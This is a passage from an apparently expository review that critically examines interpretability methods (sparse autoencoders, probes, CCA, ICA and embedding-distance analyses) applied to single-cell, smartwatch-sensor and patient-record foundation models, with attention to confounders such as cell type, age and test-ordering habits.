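ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and w, b and c are learned. The decoder then rebuilds the embedding by adding up the features' directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by its activation:

x′ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Training minimises ‖x − x′‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_m). The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second penalises activations.

For example, if the embedding is (3, 4), b is zero, and three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder can rebuild the embedding exactly in two ways. It can use activations of 3 and 4 on the first two features, or an activation of 5 on the third. The activations add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty is lower when the third feature is used alone. If inflammation in a cell tends to move its embedding along (0.6, 0.8), that feature may come to represent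 inflammation, although neither coordinate does.

Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) applied this kind to the same two models. It used 4,608 features for Geneformer's 1,152 coordinates and 2,048 for scGPT's 512, with 32 active at a time.

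A sparse autoencoder can reproduce its input accurately without learning meaningful features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features in artificial data with known features, while reproducing about 71% of the variance.

#### Choosing the age-related features

The autoencoders weren't given donors' ages, so Kendiukhov compared each feature with age afterwards. To be kept, a feature had to vary with age at least as much as with donor identity, pass a test in which donors' labels were scrambled, and reappear when the autoencoder was retrained from different starting weights. This left 132 features, 91 in scGPT and 41 in Geneformer, mostly from the two AIDA releases.

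The first condition was measured with η², the share of a feature's variance that lies between groups. Because each donor belongs to only one age class, an unadjusted η² can never be lower for donors than for age. Even if a feature were pure noise, 622 donors would account for about 21% of the variance among 3,000 cells, and four age classes for 0.1%. The filter must therefore use an adjusted η², and its strictness depends on the adjustment.

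#### Matching features to inflammation

Kendiukhov then listed the 50 genes most correlated with each feature and compared them with known biological programmes. The most common match was inflammation, especially the genes controlled by NF-κB, a protein complex that switches on inflammatory responses. Chronic low-level inflammation is a well-established part of ageing, and Kendiukhov doesn't present this link as a discovery.

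The 193 pairs of matching features overstate how closely the two models agree, because a pair is any scGPT feature and any Geneformer feature in the same cohort that share a programme and change in the same direction with age. If 25 features in one model and 7 in the other match inflammation, they make 175 pairs, the number the study found in the second AIDA release. After Kendiukhov divided inflammation into six narrower programmes and counted each feature at most once, five pairs remained in that release and none in the first. Four of the five involve NF-κB or interferon gamma, an immune signal.

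Even these matches may reflect the input more than anything the models learned. scGPT's layer 9 predicted age equally well with random weights, so Kendiukhov attributes the agreement to patterns in gene activity that both networks preserve. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) similarly found that, in language models, sparse autoencoders often produced features that scored as equally interpretable on trained and untrained networks (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). A useful control would be to train autoencoders on the random-weight Geneformer and count how many of their features match inflammation.

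### Pushing cells towards old age

Kendiukhov also edited the embeddings. For each programme, he shifted the activations of its features in the direction associated with older donors, then in the opposite direction, and then equally far in random, unrelated directions. The probe predicted an age from each edited embedding. The test required the "older" shift to raise the predicted age, the "younger" shift to lower it, and both to differ clearly from the random shifts.

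Geneformer's NF-κB features in the second AIDA release gave the strongest result. Compared with the random push, the push toward older age raised the predicted age by 0.149, and the push toward younger age lowered it by 0.133. The predicted age is apparently an average of the age classes, weighted by the probe's probabilities, so 0.149 is about 15% of the step from one class to the next.

These experiments do not test whether Geneformer uses age. The edited embedding goes straight to the probe, so Geneformer does nothing after producing the original embedding. Kendiukhov scored each push by the difference between the decoder's outputs with and without it. Because the decoder adds up directions, that difference is the size of the push multiplied by the feature's direction.

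In the earlier example, a push of 2 on the third feature adds (1.2, 1.6) to the embedding. If a linear probe's weights for age are (0.2, 0.1), its prediction rises by 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.40. Anyone could calculate this from the two lists of weights without running the model. A push along a principal component of gene activity that rises with age would raise a probe's prediction in the same way, even with no transformer involved.

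The pushes therefore measure how well the features' directions align with the probe's weights. Some alignment is expected, because Kendiukhov selected the features for their association with age and trained the probe to predict age. Kendiukhov acknowledges part of this limit by calling the result a directional association, not a causal mechanism.

Passing the test is weak evidence by itself, because 23 of 50 versions with shuffled donor ages also passed. The size of the effect is better evidence, since only one of the 50 shuffled versions had an effect as large as the real one. A comparison with random directions was less clear (p ≈ 0.06).

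An intervention like the one that changed the birth year a language model gave for Karl Popper would be judged by its effect on the model's own output, which *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes as the standard approach. Geneformer never outputs an age, but it does predict hidden genes. One could edit the NF-κB features at an early layer, run the remaining layers, and check whether the predicted genes shift towards those typical of older donors. *Causal Circuit Tracing* already removes features at one layer and runs the later ones, so the experiment is feasible.

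### The changing mix of blood cells

Holding out donors doesn't remove confounders that work the same way in everyone, and the most important one here is cell type. Naive CD8 T cells, which are immune cells that have not yet encountered their target, become scarcer with age. According to *Fast, flexible analysis of differences in cellular composition with crumblr*, age explains 35.9% of the variation in how common these cells are between people in the Yazar cohort.

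Suppose naive CD8 T cells make up 15% of young donors' blood cells and 5% of old donors'. A probe that labels these cells "young" and all others "old" is right for 15% of the young donors' cells and 95% of the old donors'. Its balanced accuracy is 55%, compared with 50% for guessing, even if the cells themselves don't change with age. The probe would be just as accurate on new donors.

Kendiukhov first tried to correct for this by reweighting the results so that all age groups had the same mix of cells. The effects barely moved. The stricter control drew new samples in which the age groups had equal shares of each cell type, ran Geneformer on them and repeated the whole analysis. In eight such runs, the effects of the older push compared with the random push were:

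| Run | Effect | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 0.149 | yes |
| Matched, 1 | 0.037 | yes |
| Matched, 2 | 0.029 | yes |
| Matched, 3 | 0.102 | yes |
| Matched, 4 | 0.005 | yes |
| Matched, 5 | 0.002 | no |
| Matched, 6 | 0.028 | yes |
| Matched, 7 | 0.075 | yes |
| Matched, 8 | 0.088 | yes |

The average is 0.046, about a third of the original effect, and seven of the eight runs passed. Kendiukhov concludes that cell types account for roughly two thirds of the signal.

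The seven passes are weaker evidence for the remaining third than they appear. The eight runs use largely the same donors and ages, so they are not independent tests, and nearly half of the shuffled versions also passed. The shuffled effects had a standard deviation of 0.055, larger than the average matched effect. But they came from the unmatched data, so a shuffled control for the matched runs would be a fairer comparison.

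The effect also varies with the choice of cells, from 0.002 to 0.102. This range is far wider than the margin of error the study gives for any single run, because those margins reflect only which donors are in the sample. In an earlier preprint, *Inflammation-Linked Aging Signals in Frozen Single-Cell Foundation Models*, none of four matched runs passed. The published version scores the pushes in a way that cancels the autoencoder's copying errors, which may explain the difference in results.

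Kendiukhov regards one third as a lower limit, because matching removes more of the influence of cell type than a regression would. But matching can only balance labelled cell types. If one label covers both naive and experienced T cells, their proportions can still differ with age, and some of the remaining signal could come from that difference.

#### Looking within one cell type

Studying a single cell type avoids most of the problem. In monocytes from the first AIDA release, the push toward older age raised the predicted age by 0.036 in Geneformer and 0.042 in scGPT. In the second release, the effects were 0.002 and −0.001. Kendiukhov attributes the difference to the additional donors, sequencing depth and a fall in monocytes from 21% to 19% of cells. The fall in monocytes is a weak explanation because the analysis includes only monocytes.

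The Allen immune atlas served as a tiebreaker. In its monocytes, the predictions after the older and younger pushes differed by 0.120, and the test passed. Kendiukhov compares this with the 0.149 from the AIDA analysis of all cells, but that figure is the gap between the older and random pushes. The AIDA gap between the older and younger pushes was 0.282, so the effect in the Allen monocytes was less than half as large. The Allen result is also based on only 445 cells from 101 donors.

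Researchers who build age predictors directly from gene activity often fit each cell type separately. *Single-cell immune aging clocks reveal inter-individual heterogeneity during infection and vaccination* built predictors for five cell types from about 1.3 million cells from 1,081 people, keeping all of each person's cells in either the training set or the test set. Probing Geneformer one cell type at a time on a sample that large would give a much firmer answer about donor age than probing 3,000 mixed cells per cohort.

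## Age, body weight and illness in wearable-sensor models

Katuwal, Koparkar and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Symbolic Structure in Health Foundation Models*, compared three Apple models that each turn a minute of smartwatch data into an embedding of 256 numbers. Coordinates at the same position in two models' embeddings are almost uncorrelated, but the right weighted combinations of coordinates correlate almost perfectly between models. An age classifier trained on one model's embeddings also works nearly as well on another's. The embeddings predict illnesses too, though for several illnesses a person's age, sex, weight and heart rate predict them about as well.

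### Three models of the same heartbeats

Two of the three models take a pulse signal as input. The watch records this signal by shining green light into the wrist and measuring how much returns, which varies with the amount of blood under the skin. One pulse model is a transformer, and the other is a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the signal. The third model, also a transformer, takes movement data from the accelerometer. Apple trained each model separately on about 20 million minutes of data from the same roughly 172,000 people, without using their ages, weights or illnesses.

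The pulse and motion signals both carry information about the heartbeat. Abbaspourazad, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Wearable Accelerometer Foundation Models for Health via Knowledge Distillation*, explain that the watch records both at once, in minutes when the wearer is nearly still. Instead of steps or gestures, the accelerometer then picks up the tiny body movements that each heartbeat causes, so the motion model receives a noisier recording of the same heart than the pulse model does.

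Training without labels can still favour properties such as age. In *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals*, Abbaspourazad, Elachqar and colleagues (2023) trained a pulse model to give similar embeddings to two recordings of the same person. A ridge probe then predicted age with an average error of 3.2 years. The error was 6.6 years when they trained the model to give similar embeddings only to two distorted copies of one recording. Age, sex and build hardly change between a person's recordings, so they help a network match recordings of the same person.

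Heart rate explains only part of wearable-sensor models' ability to predict age. According to *Benchmarking Open-Source PPG Foundation Models for Biological Age Prediction* (2026), a later Apple model predicted age with an average error of 2.4 years, compared with 6.1 years when using only heart rate and its variability.

For each model, Katuwal and colleagues averaged each person's embeddings into one list of 256 numbers. They studied 30,000 people who were not in the models' training data. They fit every alignment and classifier on 24,000 of these people and tested on the other 6,000.

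### Blood type as a negative control

The 23 yes-or-no targets cover eight groups of illnesses, sex, three age bands, four bands of body mass index (BMI, weight divided by the square of height) and seven blood types. The illness labels come from questionnaires. For example, people count as cardiac cases if they report a heart attack, heart disease, heart failure or taking beta-blockers, and as non-cases only if they say that none of these apply. Anyone else counts as missing.

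Blood type is on the list because neither sensor should reveal it, which makes it what epidemiologists call a negative control. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, say that a negative control must have no causal link to the variable under study and must be open to the same biases as the property of interest. If a classifier predicts blood type well anyway, there is probably a bias or a fault, such as the same people appearing in both training and test data. A shuffled control can reveal some of the same faults, but blood type is a real attribute with uneven group sizes and gaps in the data, so it can also reveal faults that shuffling would hide.

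Each model's average AUC across the seven blood types was between 0.51 and 0.59, so the procedure doesn't produce high scores by itself. The scores may be slightly above chance because blood type frequencies differ between populations, as does skin tone, which affects the pulse signal. *Robust Prediction of Cardiorespiratory Signals from a Multimodal Physiological System* found larger heart-rate errors from green light on darker skin. Participants also entered their own blood type in a health app, and if the study counted those who left it blank as negatives, a classifier could score above chance by detecting who fills in such forms.

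Blood type is a poor control for confounding by age because it barely varies with age. Among 467,748 Californian patients, Allen, Bakhtary and colleagues (2026) found O positive in 43.1% of those aged 18 to 45 and 38.2% of those over 75 (*ABO and RhD blood group antigen frequencies in patients and blood donors*). Their figures imply that a classifier given only each adult's age group would predict O positive with an AUC of about 0.52.

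A classifier would therefore predict blood type at close to chance even if the embeddings contained only age. So the blood-type result is almost no evidence against a purely demographic explanation of the findings, though Katuwal and colleagues cite it for that purpose. Whether someone has grandchildren would be a better control, since it depends strongly on age and should have little direct effect on the pulse. A high score in predicting it would show how well a classifier can do from age alone.

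### Matching the coordinates of two models

Two models can contain the same information even if their same-numbered coordinates are uncorrelated. In the earlier model, the coordinates e₁ = (a + b)/√2 and e₂ = (a − b)/√2 mix age a and body mass b. A second model could have the coordinates f₁ = (b − a)/√2 and f₂ = (a + b)/√2. Then e₁ is uncorrelated with f₁, and e₂ with f₂. But f₂ equals e₁ and f₁ equals −e₂, so swapping the second model's coordinates and flipping one sign makes them identical to the first model's.

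Reordering coordinates doesn't always make two models match. If a third model's coordinates are a and b themselves, no pairing of them with e₁ and e₂ is exact. An exact match requires combining e₁ and e₂, as the age probe did.

Katuwal and colleagues compared the coordinates of the convolutional pulse model and the motion transformer, which differ in sensor and architecture, with and without matching them first. Without matching, the correlations were near zero. They then paired each coordinate in one model with one in the other to maximize the total absolute correlation. The ten best pairs correlated at about 0.56, and the average over all pairs was about 0.32. With this many people, unrelated coordinates would reach only about 0.03 even after this matching.

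To recombine the coordinates, they used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds a weighted sum of coordinates in each model such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The best pairs correlated at about 0.99. Unrelated embeddings of this size would reach about 0.2 on the people used for fitting and close to zero on new people.

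Researchers therefore can't use a label for coordinate 30 in one of these models to interpret coordinate 30 in another, even though the same company trained both on the same people. They may be able to reuse a label for a direction, but only after aligning the models using embeddings of the same people from both.

The 0.99 correlation also applies only to the best-matched directions. Two embeddings could have a few pairs of directions that correlate this strongly even if they shared little more than information about age, sex and build.

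#### Why the models agree

Katuwal and colleagues relate their result to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that much of the earlier evidence came from similarity scores that rise with the networks' width and depth. After correction, the networks still placed the same items close together, but the evidence for wider similarity largely disappeared. The shared heartbeats might explain Katuwal and colleagues' correlation of 0.99, but width can't, given how many people were included. They report no untrained control, so it is unclear how strongly two random networks would correlate on these recordings.

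The agreement may also reflect differences between people more than changes from moment to moment. In 2024, Abbaspourazad and colleagues shifted, rotated and scaled the embeddings of a motion model to fit those of a separately trained pulse model, then tried to match individual minutes. The correct pulse recording ranked first among about 19,000 candidates in 0.18% of cases, compared with 0.01% by chance. However, a rotation is less flexible than CCA, and the motion model was weak, with age estimates off by an average of 7.7 years.

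### Independent components and what they track

Katuwal and colleagues used independent component analysis (ICA) to find directions with a recognisable meaning. ICA looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, so that knowing a person's value on one gives no information about their value on another. Independence is a stricter condition than being uncorrelated, so ICA can find recognisable directions when principal component analysis does not.

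Suppose a and b in the earlier example can each be only 1 or −1. Then e₁ and e₂ are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever e₁ is √2 or −√2, e₂ must be 0. ICA rotates the axes by 45°, which removes the dependence and recovers age and body mass. If a and b were normally distributed, the values would be independent after any rotation, so ICA could not identify the right axes.

A person's age and body weight are not independent of each other or of illness, so ICA can't be expected to produce separate components for age, weight and high blood pressure, even if the model has a separate direction for each.

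#### The selectivity index

For each component and target property, Katuwal and colleagues measured how much the component's values differ between people with and without that property. They used the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the values in one group would have to move to match the distribution in the other. If a property raises everyone's value by half a standard deviation, the distance is 0.5.

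The selectivity index multiplies the sum of a component's distances by a measure of how concentrated they are. That measure is 1 if only one distance is above zero and 0 if all are equal. The researchers calculated the index separately for each group of targets.

A component can have a high index without having a single meaning. Among the eight illness groups, a component with a distance of 0.8 for one illness and 0 for the rest scores 0.8. A component with a distance of 0.8 for four illnesses and 0 for the other four scores higher, at 1.45, because its concentration is 0.45 and its distances sum to 3.2.

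The strongest associations were with being over 60 and being underweight, while the index for blood type stayed low throughout. In the pulse transformer, cardiac, vascular and arrhythmia cases were associated with overlapping clusters of components. Another component was associated most strongly with sleep problems, defined as sleep apnoea or taking sleep medication. The researchers attribute this to the effect of sleep on movement, but the sensor recorded only minutes when the wearer was still. Apnoea is more common in heavier people, so the component may partly reflect weight.

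Matched components also had similar profiles of distances in the pulse and motion transformers, with a median cosine of 0.89, compared with 0.84 for the original coordinates. These figures are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem, because distances are never negative, and even two lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75. Comparing deliberately mismatched components would give a proper baseline.

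In similar work on words, *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) matched independent components across languages, including components for plants, meals and ships. *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (2024) pointed out that the earlier paper had not checked whether the same components return when ICA is run again. Katuwal and colleagues don't report such a check either. They leave sparse autoencoders to future work, and *CADENCE* (2026) has since applied one to a transformer for heart recordings.

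### Using one model's age classifier on another

Katuwal and colleagues trained logistic classifiers on one model's components and applied them to another model's components after aligning the two sets. The table shows AUCs averaged over the six ordered pairs of models. The last column uses CCA with a light penalty that pushes small weights towards zero.

| Target | Within one model | Reordered coordinates | ICA, then CCA | Principal components, then lightly sparse CCA |
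|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18–39 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Age 40–59 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Age 60 and over | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| BMI 30 and over | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Cardiac illness | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Mental illness | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Blood type O positive | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Without alignment, the classifiers scored about 0.50. For the three age bands, just reordering the original coordinates gave an AUC of 0.78 to 0.89.

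The AUC of 0.94 for the middle age band suggests that the embeddings encode age along more than one direction. With a single direction, a linear classifier could rank people from youngest to oldest or the reverse, but it couldn't rank the middle group above both others. If three quarters of the people outside the band were younger, for example, the classifier's AUC could not exceed 0.75. The ages may lie along a curve, like the curves found in language models, or something else may distinguish middle-aged wearers.

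#### Why the retention figures differ

According to the study's abstract, transferred classifiers retain more than 95% of their performance (the AUC after transfer divided by the AUC within one model). This figure describes the best settings. Principal components with lightly sparse CCA retain 94% to 100% for the illnesses, age, sex and BMI. Independent components retain 82% to 90% with the same penalty, and only 59% to 83% with the heaviest penalty, which limits each combination to a few components. The researchers interpret the independent components, which transfer less well than the principal components.

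Scaling may explain part of the gap. ICA normally gives every component the same variance, which makes weak, poorly shared directions as prominent as strong ones, whereas principal components keep their differences in variance. The study does not test this explanation.

Retention also makes weak results look better than they are, because guessing alone gives an AUC of 0.5. A classifier that fell from 0.80 to guessing would still retain 63%. O positive retains 99% in the last column, although it had hardly any signal to begin with. If we count only the part of the AUC above 0.5, the cardiac classifier's best result is still strong, at 93% with principal components and lightly sparse CCA. With ICA and CCA, it retains 63%, much less than the reported 87%.

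### Illness, age and medicines

Many illnesses become more common with age and weight, so a model could predict these illnesses fairly well by representing only those two properties. The 2023 study by Abbaspourazad and colleagues helps show how much more the pulse embeddings contain, because it includes a baseline that uses self-reported age, sex, BMI and ethnicity, plus measured heart rate.

| Target | AUC, pulse embedding | AUC, baseline |
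|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.874 | 0.844 |
| Arthritis | 0.785 | 0.782 |
| Cancer | 0.799 | 0.802 |
| Depression | 0.756 | 0.673 |
| Taking antidepressants | 0.837 | 0.658 |
| Taking beta-blockers | 0.801 | 0.685 |

The embedding does no better than the baseline for arthritis or cancer. Two of the largest gains are for medicines, and Katuwal and colleagues count people who take beta-blockers as cardiac cases and people who take antidepressants as mental-health cases. Their classifiers may therefore partly detect the effects of treatment on the heart and blood vessels rather than the illness.

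Katuwal and colleagues also compared their transferred classifiers with a baseline of age, sex and BMI, and the classifiers did better for all eight illness groups. So the embeddings contain information beyond those three properties, but it need not be specific to an illness, since fitness or smoking could also raise the scores. Testing the classifiers among people of similar age and weight would be more informative.

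The ground truth is also uncertain, because someone with undiagnosed diabetes counts as healthy and people may misremember a diagnosis. The participants are also volunteers who own an iPhone and an Apple Watch, and *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025) warns that they may differ from other people in income and interest in health.

### Averages over time and shared participants

Averaging a person's recordings makes stable properties easier to read. In the 2023 study, the average error in predicting age was 4.3 years from single minutes and 3.2 years from averaged embeddings. But averaging also removes any change in a person over time. Katuwal and colleagues therefore can't tell whether a direction that separates heavier from lighter people also tracks one person's weight loss. The Apple study has followed some participants for up to five years, so researchers could test this by comparing a person's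 embeddings before and after a change in weight.

All three models also learned from the same participants. The tests used other people, so memorising individuals can't explain the agreement. But as Katuwal and colleagues acknowledge, peculiarities of the sample could have shaped all three models in the same way. If older volunteers were unusually fit, for example, each model might link age and fitness in a way that doesn't hold elsewhere. Training each model on a different group of people, then aligning them on a new group, would show how much of the shared structure depends on this sample.

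## Laboratory values in patient-record models

A blood test gives a number with a unit, such as 1.2 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre, so laboratory values should make good ground truth for patient embeddings. But most of the evidence from patient-record transformers is less direct, consisting of lists of medical terms, pictures of clusters, and distances between embeddings. More direct comparisons with measured values show that these models can infer many laboratory results from the rest of a record, though usually only slightly better than decision trees can. These comparisons don't test single coordinates or directions.

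### How a laboratory value enters the model

A patient record is a list of timed events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and measurements, and a transformer needs a token for each one. A diagnosis code can have its own row in the embedding table, but a laboratory result is harder to represent because it combines a test with a value.

One option is to enter the value as a number. Xiang, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding*, did this for 92,938 stays in intensive care. Their model receives a table with a column for each measurement. In training, it sees only part of the values that doctors recorded and learns to reconstruct the rest. Leaving out constant terms, the initial embedding of a measurement is

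z = v·a + t·c + p

Here v is the value, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, t is the time of the test, a and c are learned lists of 64 numbers, and p is a fixed code for the column. As v rises, z moves in a straight line along a. A linear probe could therefore read the value from this first embedding almost perfectly, except at the extremes, regardless of what the later layers had learned. The researchers cap each measurement at its 5th and 95th percentiles, so no probe can distinguish between two creatinine values above the 95th percentile.

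Another option is to sort values into bins. *INTERVenE* (Oded and Shahar, 2026) uses medical rules to turn measurements into named states and trends. Glucose readings of 260 and 300 mg/dL both become "severe hyperglycaemia", while readings of 178 and 182 get different states because there is a threshold at 180. A probe could recover the exact state but only an approximate reading.

The third option is to convert the measurements to text. *Can We Generate Portable Representations for Clinical Time Series Data Using LLMs?* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents Record2Vec, in which a language model summarises 48 hours of measurements and a second model turns the summary into an embedding. The embedding can contain information about a potassium value only if the summary mentions that value or something that depends on it.

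In all three cases, decoding a value that the model received shows only that the embedding kept it. Predicting a value that the researchers withheld is a better test of what the model has learned about the patient.

### Naming coordinates by their top-ranked terms

Some older models receive only the name of a test, not its result. In *EHR2Vec*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained one such model on 49,752 clinical notes about 14,219 people with lupus in China. It represents medical terms rather than patients, giving each of 10,469 terms an embedding of 512 numbers. To interpret three arbitrarily chosen coordinates, the researchers ranked all the terms by their value on each one and read the top ten.

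| Coordinate | Top ten terms | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | Complement 3 test, complement 4 test, pregnancy, methylprednisolone, and six terms shared with 274 | Women with a history of pregnancy and lupus nephritis, positive for antinuclear antibodies, with abnormal complement |
| 274 | Urine protein test, omeprazole, aspirin, cough, and six terms shared with 180 | Patients with lupus nephritis, positive for antinuclear antibodies, on common lupus drugs, calcium and stomach medicine |
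| 480 | Ten symptoms, including facial rash, muscle tenderness and chest pain | Symptoms that often occur in lupus |

The six shared terms are lupus nephritis (a kidney disease that lupus causes), the antinuclear antibody test, and four treatments: hydroxychloroquine, prednisone, one form of methylprednisolone, and calcium with vitamin D.

The interpretations go beyond the lists, however plausible they sound. The lists name tests but give no results, so "positive" and "abnormal" come from the readers' knowledge of lupus. "Women" does too, although about 90% of the patients were female. A reader who knows the disease can turn almost any ten common lupus terms into a description of a typical patient.

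The overlap between the lists for coordinates 180 and 274 is also a problem, because it suggests that both mostly reflect one tight cluster of terms. In this model, the embeddings of hydroxychloroquine and lupus nephritis have a cosine of 0.93. If the two embeddings have equal length and lupus nephritis lies three standard deviations above average on a randomly chosen direction, we should expect hydroxychloroquine to lie about 2.8 above. The two terms will therefore appear together at the top of many lists, including lists for directions with no particular meaning.

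Coordinate 480 looks more distinctive, but 80% of the terms in the vocabulary are symptoms, so ten terms drawn at random would all be symptoms about one time in ten.

Wang and colleagues later read the lists for three more coordinates and found them coherent too, but they did not test any of the names on new data. They did test whole embeddings, by showing clinicians a term's five nearest neighbours plus one unrelated term and asking them to spot the intruder. The same test would work for coordinates, with an intruder that ranks low on the coordinate in question. Running it on random directions as well would show whether the coordinates are easier to interpret than arbitrary mixtures of them.

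### Sparse features that predict later diagnoses

Recent work still names parts of an embedding, but some of it tests those names against other data. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on frozen embeddings of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. The laboratory embeddings came from a separate model, and the autoencoder trained on them found 627 features. An automated procedure then named the features by contrasting patients.

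The researchers tested whether each feature predicted any of 141 diagnoses one to four years after the scan. Features from all three sources gave 604,185 feature-diagnosis pairs, so they required a p-value below 0.05/604,185, or about 8 × 10⁻⁸. Of the 88,407 pairs with a laboratory feature, 1,354 met this threshold.

One feature, L84, is named "azotaemia", a build-up of urea and similar waste in the blood. A rise of one standard deviation in L84 multiplied the odds of a later diagnosis of chronic kidney failure by 2.02 to 2.52, depending on the patient group. L84 predicted 76 of the 141 diagnoses in the first group, and 75 of those 76 associations replicated at another hospital. Another feature, L69, is named "impaired renal function". It predicted only seven diagnoses, all kidney-related, and mostly with smaller effects.

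These associations are good evidence that the features carry information about future health, but they don't confirm that the names are accurate. Almost any marker of poor kidney function would predict kidney failure. L84 and L69 both involve raised urea, and their names don't explain why only L84 predicts dialysis. Holland and colleagues also acknowledge that some patients may already have had the disease at the time of the scan, without a recorded diagnosis. They caution that a name describes findings that go with a feature and does not necessarily give its precise meaning.

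The features do not match laboratory values one to one. Seven features involve low albumin, a blood protein, but no single feature isolates protein loss in urine, which doctors use to grade chronic kidney disease. AlphaEarth's coordinates showed a similar mismatch with environmental variables.

Some features may also reflect a doctor's decision to order a test more than its result. Feature L121, which tracks slow electrical conduction in the heart, predicted later heart failure, but Holland and colleagues point out that doctors may have ordered the heart recording because they already suspected heart disease. This confounder is common in patient records, because a probe that only detects whether someone had a test can predict the diagnosis the doctor suspected.

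The baseline was a set of 411 markers from published studies, including single laboratory values such as low albumin. Models with these markers alone had an average AUC of 0.749 on new patients, and adding ten Glyph features per diagnosis raised it to 0.774. The added features came from scans and reports as well as laboratory tests, so the gain doesn't show how much the laboratory embedding adds to the laboratory values themselves.

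### Cluster pictures

Xiang and colleagues plotted 100,000 embeddings of single laboratory measurements with UMAP, the method also used to plot ages in language models. Measurements of the same test formed clusters. The clusters for haemoglobin and haematocrit, two closely related measures of red blood cells, were next to each other, as were those for platelets and white blood cells. The researchers write that the model isn't given the tests' identities, and they conclude that the grouping came from what it learned.

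But the model still receives each test's identity in another form, because every test has its own column and the column code p is part of every embedding. Measurements from the same column could therefore form a cluster even in a network with random weights.

The column codes might also explain which clusters are neighbours. The codes are made from sine and cosine waves, so nearby columns have similar codes. With the standard formula and 64 coordinates, the cosine similarity is about 0.97 for adjacent columns and 0.59 for columns 20 places apart. Haemoglobin and haematocrit are adjacent in both lists of tests in the paper, as are platelets and white cells. If the model's columns are in a similar order, the picture may partly reflect that order. Retraining the model with shuffled columns would settle whether it does.

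A second picture shows the embeddings of whole patients from two intensive-care units, which Xiang and colleagues divided into two clusters. The heart and vascular unit accounted for 97% of the patients in one cluster, and the general medical unit for 80% in the other. They clustered the original embeddings, so UMAP did not create the separation. However, the two units may order different tests, and the model's input includes only the tests that were done. A classifier given only a list of each patient's tests, without results, would show how much of the separation comes from ordering habits.

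Differences between hospitals can dominate plots of patient embeddings. Xian, Smoller and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised characterization of 100,272 EHR patients identifies high-risk groups and comorbidities*, plotted embeddings from a transformer trained on diagnoses and procedures, without laboratory values. They describe age as the main influence on the plot's first axis and sex as the strongest on the second. But in their analysis of variance, hospital site accounts for nearly twice as much variation as age on the first axis (sums of squares of 6.79 million and 3.52 million) and slightly more than sex on the second. They probably ranked the factors by a statistic that divides each sum by its number of parameters, which is 11 for site and one each for age and sex. That is a reasonable way to compare factors, but the plot shows total variation, not variation per parameter.

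The same study predicted patients' ages directly from their diagnoses rather than from the embeddings, with an average error of 3.5 years. The inputs included the age at which each diagnosis first appeared. A person whose record shows high blood pressure from age 67 is at least 67, so the inputs already contained some information about age. Without those onset ages, the error was 7.4 years.

### Distances between glucose states

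Calculating distances between embeddings avoids the distortions of a two-dimensional plot. Oded and Shahar trained their model on 39,954 hospital admissions of people with diabetes, then calculated cosine distances (one minus the cosine) between the initial embeddings of its named states and trends. Their figure highlights glucose and creatinine, but the distances are medians over all the measurements.

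Related states were closer together, but the design of the tokens would produce much the same pattern without any training. Each token combines four embeddings, such as those for "glucose", "glucose state", "high glucose state" and "start of high glucose state", with a fifth part that encodes the time. The researchers held the time constant, so any two tokens shared at least that part. If all five parts were random and equally long, the distance between two tokens would be the share of parts that differ.

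| Pair of tokens | Parts in common | Distance with random parts | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end of one state | 4 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.207 |
| Two values, such as normal and high glucose | 3 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.220 |
| A state and a trend of one measurement | 2 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.305 |
| Two different measurements | 1 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.442 |

The order is the same in both columns, and the proportions are similar except in the first row. Two values of the same measurement are half as far apart as two different measurements, both in the trained model and with random parts. Oded and Shahar accept that the distances fit the design and do not separate the design's effect from that of training.

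The distances also don't show whether the embeddings preserve the order of a laboratory test's values, which would be the most interesting thing to learn. If the embeddings do, "high glucose" should lie between "normal" and "severe hyperglycaemia" along some direction, and the same direction might also order creatinine values.

The model predicted complications equally well when bins based on standard deviations replaced the medical thresholds, so the medical names don't seem to matter for prediction. The names help people read the input, but they are not evidence that the model learned those concepts.

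### Do similar patients stay similar?

Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut (2026), in *A Correspondence Score for Validating Learned Patient Representations in Clinical Tabular Data*, compared embeddings directly with measured blood counts. They calculated how far apart patients are in the raw data and how far apart they are in the embedding, then scored the agreement. When the embedding has fewer numbers than the raw data, the score combines four measures:

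- whether a patient's neighbours in the embedding were also neighbours in the raw data
- what share of the original neighbours remain
- how much the distances change
- whether the order of the distances stays the same

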